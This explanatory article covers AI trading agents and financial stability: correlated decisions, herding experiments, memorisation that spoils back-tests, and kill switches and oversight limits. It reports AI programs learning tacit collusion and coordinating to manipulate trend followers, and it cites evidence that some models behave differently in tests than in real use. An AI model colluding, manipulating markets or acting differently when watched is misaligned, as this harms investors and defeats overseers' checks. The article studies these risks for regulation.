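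A little similarity goes a long way. Suppose that N funds of equal size each either buy or sell one unit, with equal probability, and that the correlation between any two funds' decisions is ρ. The typical gap between buyers and sellers, measured as a standard deviation, is

typical gap = √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

With 100 funds that decide independently, the gap is 10 units. A correlation of 0.1 between their decisions raises it to 33, and one of 0.6 raises it to 78. Adding more independent funds makes the gap smaller relative to the size of the market, but with a correlation of 0.1 the gap stays above about 32 per cent of the number of funds, however many there are.

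The randomness in a model's answers doesn't remove this problem. If a headline moves every agent's chance of selling from 50 to 80 per cent, some will still buy, but about 80 in 100 will sell.

In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that using models from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems, and that better models could reduce that protection further.

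A small contest with real money, however, suggests that different models may trade differently. In October 2025 a company called Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts, with the same data and instructions. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60 per cent. But the models traded with borrowed money, which magnifies small differences, and a single short contest involves a lot of luck. No crisis occurred during the contest, so it did not test whether the models would all sell together in one.

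### The Federal Reserve's herding experiment

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested language models for herding. They used a laboratory experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino first ran on 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

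Traders in the experiment deal in a share worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. They act one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, then buys one share, sells one or does nothing. In the first version, a computer sets the price at the share's expected value, given the trades so far.

Herding is never profitable in this version, because the price already includes what earlier trades have revealed, and only the trader's private hint is new. If the first trader buys, everyone can infer that the trader got a good hint, and the price rises from 50 to 70. If the second trader then gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out, so the share is worth 50 on average and the trader should sell at 70. If the second hint is also good, the share is worth about 84, and the trader should buy.

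In the second version, the price-setter doesn't know whether there has been any news, so it treats some of the buying as noise and raises the price more slowly. Suppose three traders have bought and the price is only 60. A fourth trader, who knows there is news, can infer that all three had good hints. Even if the fourth trader's own hint is bad, the share is worth about 84, so the profitable choice is to ignore that hint and herd with the other buyers.

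The London professionals seldom herded in the first version, though some bet against the crowd for no good reason. In the second version they herded more, but less than would have been profitable.

Hansen and Lee found that the language models made more rational decisions than the professionals and relied mainly on their private hints. They concluded that AI trading advice might lead to fewer of the bubbles that people create by following one another. But the models could be led to herd when they were explicitly told to maximise profit and herding was profitable. Some variations also showed human-like biases.

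This is good evidence that language models don't simply copy the crowd, but much weaker evidence against a market-wide move. The experiment gave each trader a separate hint, while real agents often read the same headline at the same moment. If 100 traders follow independent hints that are each right 70 per cent of the time, most of them will be wrong only about once in 100,000 trials. If they all follow one equally accurate hint, they will all be wrong 30 per cent of the time, even if none of them copies another.

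The laboratory market also leaves out borrowing, forced sales and shortages of buyers, all of which mattered in the crashes of 2007 and 2010. Each trader acts only once and can lose only a small amount.

### Simulated markets

Lopez-Lira's market is more realistic in that it has an order book, dividends, partly filled orders, and agents with different strategies, information and starting wealth. The agents consistently followed their assigned strategies, whether they were investors looking for cheap shares, trend followers or market makers. The simulated prices showed some features of real ones, including bubbles. Lopez-Lira also warns that similar prompts can produce correlated behaviour. An agent that sticks to its instructions is easier for a firm to manage, but this consistency becomes a source of risk if many firms write similar instructions. Like any simulated market, this one contains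 only the kinds of event the researcher included.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026). The project will compare how managers based on language models and managers that follow hand-written rules run simulated portfolios under the same controlled conditions. This should help to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the market they trade in. The researchers also want to find out what makes the managers' decisions more or less correlated. According to a BIS poster, they will also study what happens under stress and whether some intervention could change the agents' behaviour.

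The BIS launched the project on 4 June 2026 and has published a design but no findings. The design is about how managers divide up a portfolio, so it may be more useful for understanding a slow unwind like that of 2007 than an order book emptying within seconds.

The Wharton School finance professors Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, with Yan Ji, showed in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that trading programs can learn to act like a cartel without communicating. Each program had some information about a share's true value and learned by trial and error which trades made money. If the programs had competed fully, they would have traded aggressively and used up most of the profit. Instead they learned to trade less aggressively, and all earned more.

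Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two routes to this result. In one, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. If the price suggested that one of them had traded too aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made the original move unprofitable. The other route required no such strategy. A program that lost money by chance on a large trade would avoid large trades afterwards, even if they were profitable on average. Because all the programs learned with this bias, they all traded too cautiously. Prices then reflected less of the programs' information, and other investors found it harder to trade.

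Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research showing how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In a made-up example, speculators buy a million shares at an average of $102, knowing the shares are worth $100. The rise attracts trend followers, who push the price to $112. The speculators sell at an average of $110 and make $8 million, and the trend followers lose money when the price returns to $100. Coordination matters because if one speculator sells too early, the rise ends before the others can sell.

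This is an endogenous shift for the trend followers. Their rule may have worked when rising prices reflected good news, but prices are now rising because programs anticipate the rule.

The programs in the 2025 paper were much simpler learners than language models. They practised over a huge number of rounds in a market whose basic conditions stayed the same, and a real market would probably change before they finished learning. There is some evidence that language models can do something similar without that practice. In an experiment involving shops rather than share trading, Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models setting prices for competing products quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. The two studies make tacit collusion between trading agents plausible, but they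 don't show how likely it is in a real market with many kinds of trader.

### Models that have read about the test

A back-test is even less reliable for a language model than for an older trading program, because the model's training text may describe how the tested event turned out. This can happen with any event before the model's training cut-off, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. An agent that sells bank shares in a simulated August 2008 could be reasoning well, or it could be drawing on accounts of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy the following month.

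A model that remembers even a few past price moves can spoil a test on historical data. Suppose a share moves up or down 1 per cent each day, and a model with no forecasting ability remembers the direction on one day in 20. It guesses on the other days and gains nothing from them on average. It would still earn an average of 0.05 per cent a day, or about 12.5 per cent over a year of 250 trading days, before costs. Its forecasts would be right only 52.5 per cent of the time, so its accuracy would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

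In 2024, Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa gave Meta's Llama 2 model transcripts of companies' calls with investors in late 2019 and asked it to predict the risks the companies faced. Some of its answers mentioned Covid-19, which nobody on those calls could have known about, so the model had drawn on training data from after the calls.

Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't reliably help. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that a model could recall the exact values of some economic statistics from before its training cut-off, and recalled them about as well when told not to use later information. They also hid names and dates, but the model was still very good at working out which company a text was about.

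The clearest way to check whether a trading agent relies on memorized data is to compare its returns before and after its model's training cut-off. *Profit Mirage* (2025) made this comparison for several agents and found that their impressive returns largely disappeared after the cut-off. A firm that chose an agent based on its earlier returns would have been selecting partly for what the model had memorized about that period.

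Other studies found that memory was less of a problem. In 2023 Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin removed company names from headlines, and the model's forecasts improved, even for the period it had trained on. They concluded that the model's general associations with well-known companies hurt its forecasts more than memory helped them. In 2025 Songrun He and colleagues trained a series of models, each only on text available up to a given date. These models predicted the next day's share returns from news about as well as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that memory improved the ordinary model's predictions only modestly.

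The amount of distortion therefore seems to depend on the task. A model can rely less on memory when judging whether one headline is good or bad news than when running a portfolio through a famous crash. At least part of the forecasting ability is real. When Lopez-Lira and Tang tested ChatGPT in 2023 on headlines from after its cut-off, its judgments still helped to predict the next day's returns. In later data the advantage shrank as more people used language models, which is consistent with their trades moving prices towards the same forecasts.

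None of this solves the problem for crises. The events a firm would most like to test an agent on, such as the unwind of 2007 and the Flash Crash, are among the most written about. Testing only on data from after the model's training cut-off avoids this but leaves very few crises. If one comes every five years on average, a test covering the six months after the cut-off has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. By the time a longer test finished, the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

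Trading agents can also be tested in invented crises. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology companies and universities, recommended war games with unexpected inputs. But Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so an agent that sells in an orderly way in an invented crash might not do so in a real one.

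### Approving every action

Breeden said in June that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. For example, an agent that reviews 500 shares every ten minutes makes 50 decisions a minute. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the firm needs 100 people to supervise one agent, and few firms would use an agent that required so many.

A firm could instead ask for approval only when an order is unusually large. That would catch some mistakes by a single agent, but a market-wide move can consist entirely of orders of ordinary size. A supervisor who sees one agent sell 2,000 shares for a good reason can't tell that agents at 300 other firms are doing the same. Breeden therefore argued that regulators now also had to ask whether the whole system could observe and contain what the models did, as well as whether each firm could use its models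 well.

### Halts and kill switches

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, warned in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) about AI trading agents that firms might build in future. Hall wanted every trading algorithm to have internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch, and wanted its manager to take responsibility for any harm, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, but named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

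The same committee later criticised the Bank for taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In April 2026 Breeden rejected this and pointed to the Bank's simulations of AI agents, which focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June Breeden said the work could explore whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Agents' goals could also include a public objective, such as keeping markets orderly. By September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

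Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall returned to the subject in November 2026 and warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The Wharton researchers have simulated such collusion.

Later that month, the FPC wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Business Quarter reported that the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The committee also recognised that agents could put pressure on markets even if each one did what its owner intended.

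A trading halt aimed at faulty AI would have no fault to detect if the agents were working properly, and even a real fault could take hours to diagnose. Existing circuit breakers avoid this problem because they respond to prices, whatever the cause. An AI-specific halt would also have to identify which orders came from agents, and the FPC noted in its assessment that firms still need ways to establish which system started a transaction, and for whom.

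Stopping only the agents could also make a fall worse. Suppose that traders want to buy 100 units and sell 120, a gap of 20, and that agents account for 50 of the purchases and 40 of the sales. Without the agents, the remaining traders want to buy 50 units and sell 80, so the gap grows to 30. If agents had accounted for 20 of the purchases and 60 of the sales, the same halt would have turned a shortage of buyers into a surplus. Regulators would need to know whether the agents were net buyers or net sellers, and that could change within minutes. Halting all trading avoids this problem, but it also stops people who have good reasons to trade.

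According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some members raised a further objection, asking whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off a system also impeded payments across the financial system. These were members' personal views, not Bank policy.

How serious this is depends on where the switch acts. If a bank uses one AI platform both to trade and to screen payments for fraud, switching off the platform stops both. Blocking orders where the harness sends them to the exchange would stop only the trading. The narrower switch seems clearly better, but a firm that can't sell its shares may still be unable to raise cash it owes that day. Somebody would also have to take over the positions the agent already holds.

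Some consortium members asked whether any of this was new, since ordinary trading algorithms can also cause crashes. Others cited the randomness of AI systems and the scale of their use as differences. Dependence on suppliers is probably a more important one. A firm's own engineers make the changes to a hand-written trading program, but members noted that an outside supplier can update a model at short notice. One update could therefore change how agents behave at many firms on the same day, without any of those firms having chosen the change.

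A price-based halt would not catch every failure of this kind. In its June discussion, the consortium distinguished fast contagion, which could spread within minutes of an outage at a supplier, from small shared errors that build up slowly and become visible only when someone compares firms. Slow errors might never trigger a circuit breaker, so some members wanted firms to report their systems' outputs voluntarily. A kill switch is no use in an outage, because the agents have already stopped, at a moment nobody chose. Each firm would need a fallback that doesn't depend on the same supplier, such as a simple hand-written program that can slowly reduce the firm's positions.
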